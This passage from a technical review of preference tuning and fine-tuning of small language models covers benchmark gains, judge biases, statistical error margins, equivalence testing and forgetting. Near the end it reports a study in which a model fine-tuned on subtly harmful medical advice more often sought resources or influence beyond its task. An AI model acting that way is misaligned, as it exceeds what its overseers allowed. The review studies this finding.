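The most informative null result concerns Qwen3-8B. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025) mainly studies which layers of a network should carry the LoRA matrices, but its appendix describes a case it calls a "headroom boundary". DPO on Qwen3-8B with LoRA in every layer lowered the loss from 0.693 to 0.679, so the model learned to favour the chosen answers a little more, but its own answers did not improve. Qwen3-Max, a larger model that served as judge, rated them 3.31 out of 5 before DPO and 3.26 after.

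Two other judges compared the answers to 1,000 prompts side by side, in both orders. One preferred the trained model on 0.9% more prompts than it preferred the untrained one, and the other on 2.2% more. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals are about 6% and 8%, so the results rule out a large gain but not a small one.

Chen and colleagues did improve Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by training them on 10,000 pairs that people had labelled for helpfulness or harmlessness. Scores rose by 0.20, 0.15 and 0.43 on the five-point scale. The name "Qwen2.5-7B" refers to a pretrained base model, and the post-trained version adds "Instruct" to the name. "Qwen3-8B", which did not improve, is the name of a post-trained model. The gains therefore appeared only in the models that had not gone through alignment. The largest Qwen2.5 model improved most, so a more capable model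 does not necessarily have less room to improve.

The comparison is not clean, however, because the Qwen3-8B result comes from an earlier version of the team's software, and they later found a fault in how that version separated prompts from answers. The same version also produced no gain for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on another preference dataset, HelpSteer2, so the data matter as well as the starting point.

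Other experiments on base models show how much the same methods can improve a model that starts out weak. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used pretrained models to isolate what each stage of post-training adds. A judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of news articles to human-written ones 16% of the time. After SFT on a larger model's summaries, this rose to 83%. But a base model can also have little to gain on some tasks. OLMo-3-7B already won 57% of comparisons on cooking questions, and the best method in the study raised this to only 68.5%.

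### Training directly on the tested skill

Gains are much larger when the training data closely match the test. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 Instruct checkpoints with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training prompts were GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, and the main test was its separate set of 1,319 problems. Li built preference pairs from the models' own attempts for the preference methods and used the dataset's reference solutions for SFT.

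The table gives the starting accuracy and the change in percentage points. IPO is similar to DPO but uses a squared loss, and SGRPO is a version of GRPO. A dash means Li did not run that combination.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | +14.4 | +23.2 | +7.7 | +0.6 |
| DPO | +14.4 | +17.9 | +3.8 | +8.0 |
| IPO | +14.9 | +21.1 | – | +5.5 |
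| KTO | +14.3 | +20.0 | +4.6 | +4.4 |
| SimPO | +6.5 | +7.5 | −3.8 | +10.0 |
| SGRPO | +12.9 | +26.8 | – | – |

These gains come from instruct checkpoints, and at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters they are far larger than any gain in the chat experiments. But much of the improvement may be in answer format, because Li's scorer counted only answers in the expected form. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 1.5B checkpoint in a different way, before any further training, and reported 66.2% on GSM8K, higher than any of Li's trained versions.

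The best method at 1.5B, SGRPO, gained 26.8 points, while the best at 7B, SimPO, gained 10.0. But the 7B model started with fewer errors. SGRPO removed 39% of the 1.5B model's errors and SimPO removed 41% of the 7B model's, so by this measure training was about as effective at both sizes.

SFT was one of the best methods on the smaller models, but it gained only 0.6 points at 7B. This is probably because SFT trains the model to imitate fixed solutions, which help only if they are better than the ones the model already writes. The preference methods learned from differences between the model's own attempts, and those differences were still useful at 7B.

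SGRPO was slightly worse than DPO at 0.5B but the best method at 1.5B. Li thinks the larger model found enough correct solutions to learn from, and a rough calculation is consistent with this. SGRPO sampled four answers per problem, and a group was wasted if its answers were all right or all wrong. If all problems were equally hard, about 42% of the 0.5B model's groups would have been wasted at the start of training, compared with 23% of the 1.5B model's. At 0.5B, reinforcement learning took three hours on two graphics cards, while SFT took four minutes on one.

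Outside GSM8K, the differences between methods almost disappeared. At 1.5B, scores from five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on the harder MATH problems. Their average scores on three tests of common sense and general science were within 0.47 points of each other, and none fell more than 0.3 points below the untrained checkpoint's 59.3%. At 7B, the largest drop in this average was 0.6 points.

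Li's runs improved the trained skill with almost no measurable loss in other skills. The runs used a low learning rate and were short, typically 14 to 27 minutes for a 1.5B model. However, Li tested for side effects only with multiple-choice questions and did not test coding or instruction-following.

### How much the choice of algorithm matters

Researchers have published dozens of DPO variants, usually with evidence that the new one is better. Li trained the 1.5B checkpoint with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each, and no variant was significantly better than plain DPO.

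With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if all the methods were equally good. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. This lowered the threshold to 0.0026. The top variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for plain DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 was too high to count as significant. The only significant difference was for SimPO, which did 11.5 points worse.

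Some variants may still be better than others. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the five runs, so a variant that was truly three or four points better could easily have missed the threshold. Li also used each method's published default settings, and some might have done better with tuning. But with differences this small and uncertain, trying new loss functions is unlikely to turn a poor result into a good one.

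Rankings also change between experiments. ORPO came first among Li's 20 methods, but it badly damaged two of the three checkpoints that Sinha and colleagues trained. They found that ORPO had greatly weakened an internal feature in both damaged models but not in SmolLM3, whose MT-Bench score hardly changed. This finding doesn't explain the damage, which could also have come from a training setting that suited one model and not the others.

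In Li's study, SimPO was the worst of the offline methods (those that train on a fixed dataset) at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B, but the best at 7B. Li trained only the 7B model with LoRA, which might have caused the change. To check, Li trained the 3B model with and without LoRA. SimPO scored 6.9% both times, so LoRA is probably not the reason.

The reversal is less certain than it looks. A software fault made Li's runs process the data in the same order regardless of the random seed. Li fixed the fault and repeated the experiments at 1.5B and 3B but not at 7B, so each 7B score still amounts to a single run. SimPO also ranks only fourth of the five at 7B under a scorer that is less strict about format. Size cannot be the only factor, because Sinha and colleagues found that SimPO was the best method on one 3B checkpoint, Llama, and the worst on another, SmolLM3.

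Chen and colleagues tested where to place the LoRA matrices, putting a fixed number of trainable parameters either in the middle third of the layers or across all of them. Concentrating them in the middle lowered the DPO loss on pairs the models had not trained on, by 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.006 for Llama-3.1-8B, but did not reliably give better answers. One of two judges preferred the concentrated version of Qwen and the other found no clear difference, while both preferred the spread-out version of Llama.

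The practical advantage of training only the middle layers was that it used about 18 gigabytes less memory and made each step 19% faster. A lower preference loss is weak evidence that a model has improved. For Qwen3-8B, the loss fell almost as far as it did for Qwen2.5-7B, but the judges found no improvement.

### Better example answers

The largest gains on chat benchmarks come from changing the answers in the training data. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS*, generated answers with a mixture of agents. In this set-up, four models with between 27 and about 140 billion parameters each drafted an answer to a prompt, and a fifth, with 110 billion, combined the drafts into a single better answer. The team used about 66,000 of these combined answers, mostly to UltraFeedback prompts, for SFT.

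For the 8B model, they then added a round of DPO on 6,000 prompts. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and another mixture of large models chose the best and the worst. The table includes Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares the model's answers to 500 difficult user requests with GPT-4's answers. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
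|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 7.64 | 19.9 | 14.2 |
| after SFT | 8.11 | 35.4 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.01 | 22.3 | 19.5 |
| after SFT | 8.33 | 43.8 | 40.8 |
| after SFT and DPO | 8.58 | 57.2 | 48.3 |

Wang and colleagues' paper also gives a second, higher set of starting scores for the 8B model, 26.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 28.0 on Arena-Hard. Measured from the higher Arena-Hard score, the gain from SFT is 13 points rather than 21. Either figure is still far larger than the gains from ordinary preference data.

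The result depended on who wrote the answers, rather than on the prompts or the method. The 8B checkpoint scored 22.3 on AlpacaEval 2 before this training. SFT on the original answers in the same datasets lowered its score to 14.5, while SFT on the mixture's answers to largely the same prompts raised it to 43.8.

The results only partly support the explanation that such gains come from a stronger model passing on abilities that the small one lacks. The five large models scored between 37 and 52 on AlpacaEval 2 by themselves, well above the 8B checkpoint, but training the checkpoint on answers picked at random from the five brought it to only 25.3. Choosing the best of the five answers with a reward model raised this to 35.6, and combining them raised it to 43.8. Selecting and combining the answers therefore contributed most of the gain.

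Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve without a stronger teacher. They built a small mixture from Gemma-2-9B-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Gemma, the strongest of the three, also combined the drafts. They then trained Gemma on the combined answers, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 48.5 to 54.2. In the main experiment, SFT on answers from much larger models had raised that score by 6.4 points. Using the larger models therefore added less than a point to the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and about two points on Arena-Hard.

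No individual model in the small mixture was better than Gemma, but the mixture scored 58.6. Gemma wrote better answers with other models' drafts than it could alone, and SFT then taught it to write answers closer to those without the drafts. The gain still came from better example answers, each of which took more computing time to produce.

Despite these gains, the Llama model did worse on some tests. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, the 8B checkpoint fell from 66.7% to 57.9% after SFT and to 53.5% after DPO. Its MMLU score fell by about two points, while its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 22.7% to 34.3%. Gemma kept nearly all of its scores. The paper describes these losses as slight and says performance recovered during DPO, which is true of the average across four tests but not of coding.

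### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Geng and colleagues took the opposite approach, filtering UltraFeedback to exclude answers from models that users had rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Even the chosen answer in each remaining pair therefore came from a weaker model. They trained two instruct checkpoints, either with SFT on the chosen answers or with DPO on the pairs, and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks.

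| Checkpoint | Start | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating weak answers made both models worse, and the stronger one lost more. But learning to prefer a weak answer over an even weaker one slightly improved both models. Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if both are worse than its own.

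In another test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers over those of the 3B version. The chosen answers were therefore no better than what the model already wrote, yet its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2.

The idea is easiest to follow in logistic regression, a simple model that Geng and colleagues analyze in detail. Suppose a student with parameters θ predicts a yes-or-no label for each input x, where a label y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Training it to make the label y more likely changes θ in the direction

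( y − σ(θ·x) ) x

where σ(θ·x) is the student's current probability of saying yes. Now train it to favour the label y_c from a better teacher and to avoid the label y_r from a worse one. Subtracting one update from the other gives

( y_c − y_r ) x

The student's prediction cancels out, so only the disagreement between the teachers matters. If the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the average update points in the direction of the better teacher's parameters minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length 1.

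Accuracy in this theoretical model depends on the cosine between a model's parameters and the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Suppose the student's cosine is 0.9, the better teacher's is 0.6 and the worse one's is 0.4. Both teachers are much less accurate than the student, but the difference between them has a component of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the true direction, so it can still improve the student. The teachers' mistakes also add noise, which rarely aligns with the student's own mistakes when there are many parameters but builds up if training continues too long.

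Headroom appears in this theory as well. The useful part of the signal is

( α_c − α_r ) × ( 1 − α₀² )

where α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. With the two teachers above, the signal is 0.15 for a student at 0.5 but only 0.038 for a student at 0.9. The same pairs therefore teach the weaker student about four times as much.

The approach also worked at a larger scale, when Geng and colleagues applied DPO to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model that had gone through SFT but not preference training. The chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the rejected ones from its 1.5-billion-parameter version, and no judge checked which was better. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same model on Tülu's official preference data, which rely on answers from models of around 70 billion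 parameters and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, raised the score to 63.0.

The two answers had to differ enough in quality. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from different pairs of Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Gains grew until the average difference reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. When Tülu learned to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model over those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, its average score fell below where it had started. DPO had made both answers in each pair less likely, and they suspect that Tülu was unlearning answers better than its own.

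### Judges that reward length and style

A language model that judges chat answers may rate longer or more heavily formatted ones higher, so part of a large gain may come from a change in presentation. In Yao and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the small average gain in AlpacaEval win rate was mostly due to longer answers. Six of the eight training losses they tested raised the ordinary win rate, but only one raised the length-corrected rate, by 0.7 points. On average, the trained models gained 1.0 point before the correction and lost 1.5 points after it.

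Style might explain the gain from the mixture of agents. The small models learned from answers that a large model had edited to be comprehensive and well structured. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length, so length cannot explain all of the gain, but they are not corrected for headings, bullet points or a confident tone.

Geng and colleagues showed how strongly preference training can amplify a feature of style. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. They trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three such sections and the rejected one had two. Afterwards it wrote 81 per answer and turned nearly every word into a heading. SFT on the three-section answers instead lowered the number from 5.9 to 4.4. The DPO pairs favored more sections but didn't indicate an upper limit. A model can learn the same preference from an ordinary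 dataset if the chosen answers tend to have more formatting than the rejected ones, and a judge that favors formatting will score the change as an improvement.

Tests with checkable answers help to separate style from ability, and Tülu's gain was partly real by this measure. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose most, from 12.2 to 36.1, and accounts for about a third of the improvement in its average. But its scores also rose on tests that don't depend on a judge's taste: MATH (31.2 to 42.6), GSM8K (76.0 to 83.4) and IFEval (71.3 to 78.6).

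In the mixture-of-agents results, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 35 points on AlpacaEval 2, but its average on knowledge, coding, science and mathematics fell slightly. The training probably improved how the model presents and organizes an answer more than its ability to find the right one. Users may value that, but this kind of gain is not a reason to expect better reasoning.

### Skills the maker had trained less

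The best explanation for many large gains is that the checkpoint's maker had not finished training it. Tülu-3-8B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are the same size and come from the same family of pretrained models. They differ mainly in that Meta had already completed Llama's preference training, while Tülu had only gone through SFT. Geng and colleagues tested both on the same eight benchmarks, so the two models' averages are directly comparable.

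| Checkpoint | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 56.6 | 64.9 | +8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 64.5 | +0.6 |

The two models finished within half a point of each other. Tülu's gain was about fourteen times as large because it started seven points lower. The models were trained on different pairs, so the data may explain some of the difference in gains. But OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another model without a preference stage, also gained 5 points on the full set of 11 benchmarks. The difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-8B in Chen and colleagues' experiments fits the same pattern.

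A finished instruct checkpoint can still have skills that its maker trained less, and an average score can hide them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.2 points overall from weak pairs, but 3.7 on AlpacaEval 2. Gemma-2-9B-it started at 47 on that benchmark, and the mixture of agents added only 6 points in the SFT stage, compared with 21 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's makers had already trained it heavily on answers from stronger models. Uneven earlier training may also be why harmlessness often has more room to improve than helpfulness.

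Readers of work on a new alignment method should therefore check which checkpoint the training started from. The model's name often indicates this, since a suffix such as "SFT" means that the model has not yet had preference training.

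## How scoring errors and noise imitate gains and losses

Many of the reported gains and losses for small instruct checkpoints are between one and three points, and the usual benchmarks are too small to measure such differences reliably. Larger differences can also be false, because a scoring program may reject the starting checkpoint's correct answers or a judge may score answers higher just for being longer.

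### How much a score varies by chance

GSM8K's 1,319 test questions stand in for all the grade-school word problems someone could have written, and a different 1,319 would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics that follow from this view. For right-or-wrong questions, the typical size of the chance error is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

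where p is the score and n the number of questions. For a model that scores 75% on GSM8K, this is 1.2 points. If two such models have independent errors, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% margin of 1.96 times that, or ±3.3 points. Two equally good models could easily end up 2 points apart.

The margin shrinks if both models answer the same questions and the analysis compares them question by question. Questions that both get right or both get wrong then cancel out. Let b be the share of questions that only the trained model gets right, and c the share that only the starting checkpoint gets right. The gain is b − c, and

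standard error = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

If the models disagree on 10% of questions, the margin of error on GSM8K falls to about ±1.7 points. Calculating this requires the results for each question, which many papers don't publish.

A margin describes a result after the test. Before it, a team needs to know how small a difference the test could detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the difference must be at least 2.8 standard errors. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this figure to state how small a change in behaviour a set of test questions can reveal. For a one-point difference at 75% accuracy, it implies

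- unpaired: 2.8² × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 29,000 questions
- paired, with 10% disagreement: 2.8² × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 8,000 questions

The table gives the smallest difference that three common tests can detect under the same assumptions.

| Test | Questions | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 13.4 points | 6.9 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.7 points | 2.4 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |

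Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's HumanEval score fell from 66.7% to 57.9% after SFT on the mixture-of-agents answers, a drop of about 14 problems. This is within the unpaired margin of ±10 points, so it could be chance. After DPO the score fell further, to 53.5%, and the total drop of 13 points is outside the margin.

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. MT-Bench has a milder form of this problem because the two turns of each conversation share a topic, so they provide less information than two separate questions would.

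### Training seeds and multiple comparisons

The margins so far apply to comparisons between two fixed models. A claim about a training method must also allow for differences between training runs, because a new random seed changes the order of the data and produces a slightly different model. In Li's corrected runs at 1.5B, three KTO models that differed only in their random seed scored 48.9%, 51.3% and 53.2%.

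Three DPO runs with different seeds each scored exactly 51.18% because the software ignored the seed. After Li fixed this fault, the DPO runs averaged 49.1%, and SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. Identical scores from different seeds therefore suggest a fault rather than a very stable method.

For a gain over a fixed checkpoint, the two kinds of error combine roughly as

standard error = √( question error² + (seed standard deviation)² / number of runs )

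A single run has a margin of error of ±4.3 points if the question error is 0.87 points, as in the paired GSM8K example, and the seed standard deviation is 2 points. Averaging five runs reduces the margin to ±2.4 points.

The comparison of 20 DPO variants could not reliably detect a one-point effect, although Li states that five runs per method gave an 80% chance of doing so. Plain DPO's scores varied so much between runs that the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection is therefore at least 4 points, even before the correction for 19 comparisons.

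Holm's method is a less strict alternative to the Bonferroni correction that Li used. A team that tries six methods on eight benchmarks makes 48 comparisons. Under Holm's method, the team compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/48, the next smallest with 0.05/47 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to all 36 pairs among nine instruction-tuned models, using their published MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after the correction, though each would have passed the 5% threshold as a single comparison. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and a paired analysis of per-question results might have separated some of these models. Still, gaps of about a point remained doubtful even though MMLU has over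 ten times as many questions as GSM8K.

### When the starting score is too low

If a scorer misses some of the starting checkpoint's correct answers, training can produce an apparent gain just by making those answers easier to recognize. For example, a program that compares text would reject 1/e² − 1/6 if the answer key has (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*).

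GSM8K scorers often have two matching rules. Strict matching accepts the final number only in a prescribed form, such as after four hash signs. Flexible matching usually takes the last number in the answer. Li's untrained 3B checkpoint scored 10.7% under strict matching and 62.9% under flexible matching, so the strict rule rejected most of its correct answers.

Whether training raises or lowers the score depends on the scoring rule. The last column below is the strict score divided by the flexible one, a rough estimate of the share of correct answers that were in the expected form.

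| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Strict | Flexible | Correct answers in expected form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.7 | 62.9 | 17% |
| After SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 41% |
| After DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 38% |
| After SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 17% |

SFT gained 7 points and DPO gained 6 under strict matching, but they lost 19 and 20 points, respectively, under flexible matching. The trained models used the right format more often but apparently solved fewer problems.

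The loss may be smaller than it looks, because each result comes from a single run and flexible matching also makes mistakes. It takes the last number in the output as the answer, which can be wrong if the model keeps writing after it has answered. This probably explains why the 7B model trained with SimPO scored 4.9 points lower under flexible matching than under strict. Even so, the strict scores at 3B are not evidence of better mathematical ability.

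Li's starting scores also look low beside those in the Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which tested the same instruct checkpoints on GSM8K.

| Size | Li, untrained | Li, best trained model | Qwen team, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.5 | 49.6 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 58.0 | 73.2 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 86.7 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 |

At every size, Li's best trained model scored lower than the Qwen team's figure for its starting checkpoint. The two groups used different test set-ups, and developers have an incentive to choose one that suits their model. But Geng and colleagues measured 66.2% for the 1.5B checkpoint before further training, which is much closer to the Qwen team's 73.2% than to Li's 31.2%.

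Learned formatting probably accounts for all of the gain at 3B. It could also account for the entire 26.8-point gain at 1.5B, where the best trained model scores below both outside measurements of the untrained one. At 7B, some of the improvement may be real. The trained models scored between 80% and 85% under flexible matching, but Li gives no flexible score for the untrained checkpoint, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from formatting.

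Reliable formatting is useful if another program has to read the answers. But a clearer prompt with a few worked examples may make formatting just as reliable without training, and so without an alignment tax. A fair comparison therefore requires giving the untrained checkpoint the best available prompt and scoring both models under both scoring rules.

### Re-examining gains from reinforcement learning

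Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in a group of widely shared papers. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), they compared the starting scores reported in seven reinforcement-learning papers with official figures or standardized tests of the same models. Most of the papers had understated the starting score, and in several the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly.

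One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 even when the training rewards were random, compared with 28.8 points when they were correct. The paper gave the model's score before this training as about 49%, but Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured it at 64.3%. Each gain would be about 15 points smaller if measured from the higher score.

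That subtraction is not quite fair, because it takes the trained score from one set-up and the untrained score from another. A better set-up might have raised both scores. The comparison therefore makes the size of the gains uncertain but doesn't show that they were zero. Finding out requires testing both models in the same set-up, and Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained weights so that others can do this.

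Hochlehnert and colleagues ran such tests on models with public weights. Many were made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on a larger model's written reasoning. One test was AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. Before reinforcement learning, the small model's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across repeated runs. Changing only the computer hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points.

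The Open-RS models had reportedly gained 10 to 15 points on several tests. Averaged over ten runs, the three versions scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the original model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They judged only one of the reinforcement-learning versions, DeepScaleR, clearly better across the tests. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on the 2025 exam, where the original model scored 22.3%.

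Another version, FastCuRL, gained 7.6 points on the 2024 exam but 4.7 on the newer one. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such declines as a sign of overfitting to older tests, but with only 30 questions, they could also be due to chance. Averaging many runs removes the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck of which questions are on the exam. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. A 30-question score would then have a standard error of about 5 points, however many times the model took the test.

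Some gains did hold up, and as in the chat experiments, they came from better example answers or from a starting model that had not yet gone through alignment. SFT of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning from a stronger model produced OpenThinker-7B, raising the score from 77.1% to 88.3% on MATH-500 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, from 64.3% to as much as 79.4% on MATH-500, though the Qwen team's instruct version scored 82.9%.

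### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well because it saw the test questions during pretraining, a problem called contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems.

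Llama-3.1-8B completed only 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems, so their wording was not easy to guess. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the LiveMathBench problems published after Qwen2.5's release, so its success on MATH-500 did not come from a general ability to complete the wording of maths problems. The general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems and also none of the newer ones.

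The Qwen team had tried to prevent this with a filter, but it evidently missed some copies. The filter removed a training passage if the passage shared at least 13 tokens in the same order with a test question and those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter text.

Contamination can make a gain look smaller or larger than it is. If the starting checkpoint already recalls the test answers, its score has little room to rise, and useful training may seem to do nothing. If it recalls them only under some prompts, training may make recall more frequent, which looks like better reasoning.

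Wu, Zhang and colleagues think random rewards helped Qwen on MATH-500 because the model could recall the problems. When they trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved it steadily. But long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new to the model. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links such conflicting results to how well a model suits the task, which could also explain the difference.

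The completion tests covered base models and did not include GSM8K, so they do not show that contamination affected Li's results. The safest check is to repeat a comparison on questions written after the model's release, or on a model from another family.

### Judges that favour length or position

A language model that judges chat answers can favour whichever answer comes first. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a trained model that always appears first will win 60% of comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders brings the result back to 50%.

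Length is harder to deal with, because training often changes it. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the trained model writes the longer answer in 80% of pairs. The trained model's win rate is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The trained model appears to have a 6-point advantage, although its answers are no better. It wins 60% of the comparisons in which its answer is longer and 40% of those in which its answer is shorter. Weighting the two groups equally gives 50%, the correct result. The same check works for headings, bullet points or any other feature that a program can count.

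A judge's bias towards long answers favours the trained model if training has made its answers longer. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, but that is reasonable only for biases that affect both sets of answers equally.

Scoring the same answers twice does not reveal a consistent bias, because a judge that always scores longer answers higher would do so both times. When Kaplan had a classifier label 600 answers twice, the labels agreed 98.5% of the time, but that agreement does not rule out such a bias.

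However, a length correction may remove part of a real improvement, because some answers are longer due to a necessary warning or a step that shorter answers omit. Having people compare a sample of answers of similar length can help separate real improvements from the effect of length on scores.

### Showing that a capability survived

Papers often report that alignment training caused "no significant drop" in other skills. This means only that the statistical test could not rule out zero loss. That result is more likely when the benchmark is small. On HumanEval, for example, a model could lose 8 points without the drop being significant in an unpaired comparison.

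Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and deliberately corrupted some of the rewards. When the corruption affected 20% of the groups of answers, the average score stayed within one point of the result with clean rewards. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the data are consistent with both no loss and a loss of nearly three points.

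To show that a skill survived, a team needs an equivalence test, usually the "two one-sided tests" procedure, or TOST. The team first chooses a margin, the largest change it would consider unimportant. It then runs two tests, each at the 5% level, to see whether the data rule out a loss at least that large and a gain at least that large. If the data rule out both, the true change is probably within the margin. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

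In the Plesner example, the 90% interval runs from roughly −2.5 to +1.4 points, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points and fail one with a margin of 1. Only losses matter for an alignment tax, so a team can run just the one-sided test for losses larger than the margin, known as a non-inferiority test.

The team has to choose the margin before it sees the results, or it could pick one just wide enough to pass. Instead of fixing margins in advance, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, so that readers can apply their own standard. A sensible margin depends on how the model will be used. A 2-point loss in mathematics may not matter for a customer-service assistant but could be unacceptable for a tutor.

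Equivalence tests need plenty of data. If training has left accuracy unchanged but the two models' results differ on 10% of questions, a test with a one-point margin needs about 8,600 questions to have an 80% chance of passing. GSM8K alone has enough questions for a margin of about 2.5 points. With too few questions, an equivalence test fails to show that accuracy was preserved, whereas the usual test would report a reassuring "no significant drop".

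Each important skill needs its own test, because an average can hide a loss. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven kinds of behaviour before and after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The overall score did not change, although two of the seven clearly did. A claim that requires every skill to pass needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because each added test makes the claim harder to support.

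Even when two models pass an equivalence test, the result applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. One set of questions tested whether the models would seek more resources or influence than their task required. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the share of acceptable answers differed by 1.2 points, and the 95% interval of −3.2 to +1.4 lay well within a 5-point margin. With reasoning switched off, the share was 30 points lower for the model trained on harmful advice.

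## How drift from the starting model erases abilities

Some losses after further training are far too large to be noise. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU exam questions. Its MMLU score rose by 11.1 points, but its average score on tests of other abilities fell by 38.5. With GRPO on the same questions, the MMLU score rose by 14.6 points and the other scores did not fall.

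Researchers call such a loss forgetting. A network's abilities share the same parameters, so an update that improves one can damage others. The damage tends to grow as the model's answers drift from those of the starting checkpoint, but drift doesn't predict it perfectly. Some of the damage is a change in how the model tends to answer, which a little training can reverse.

### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

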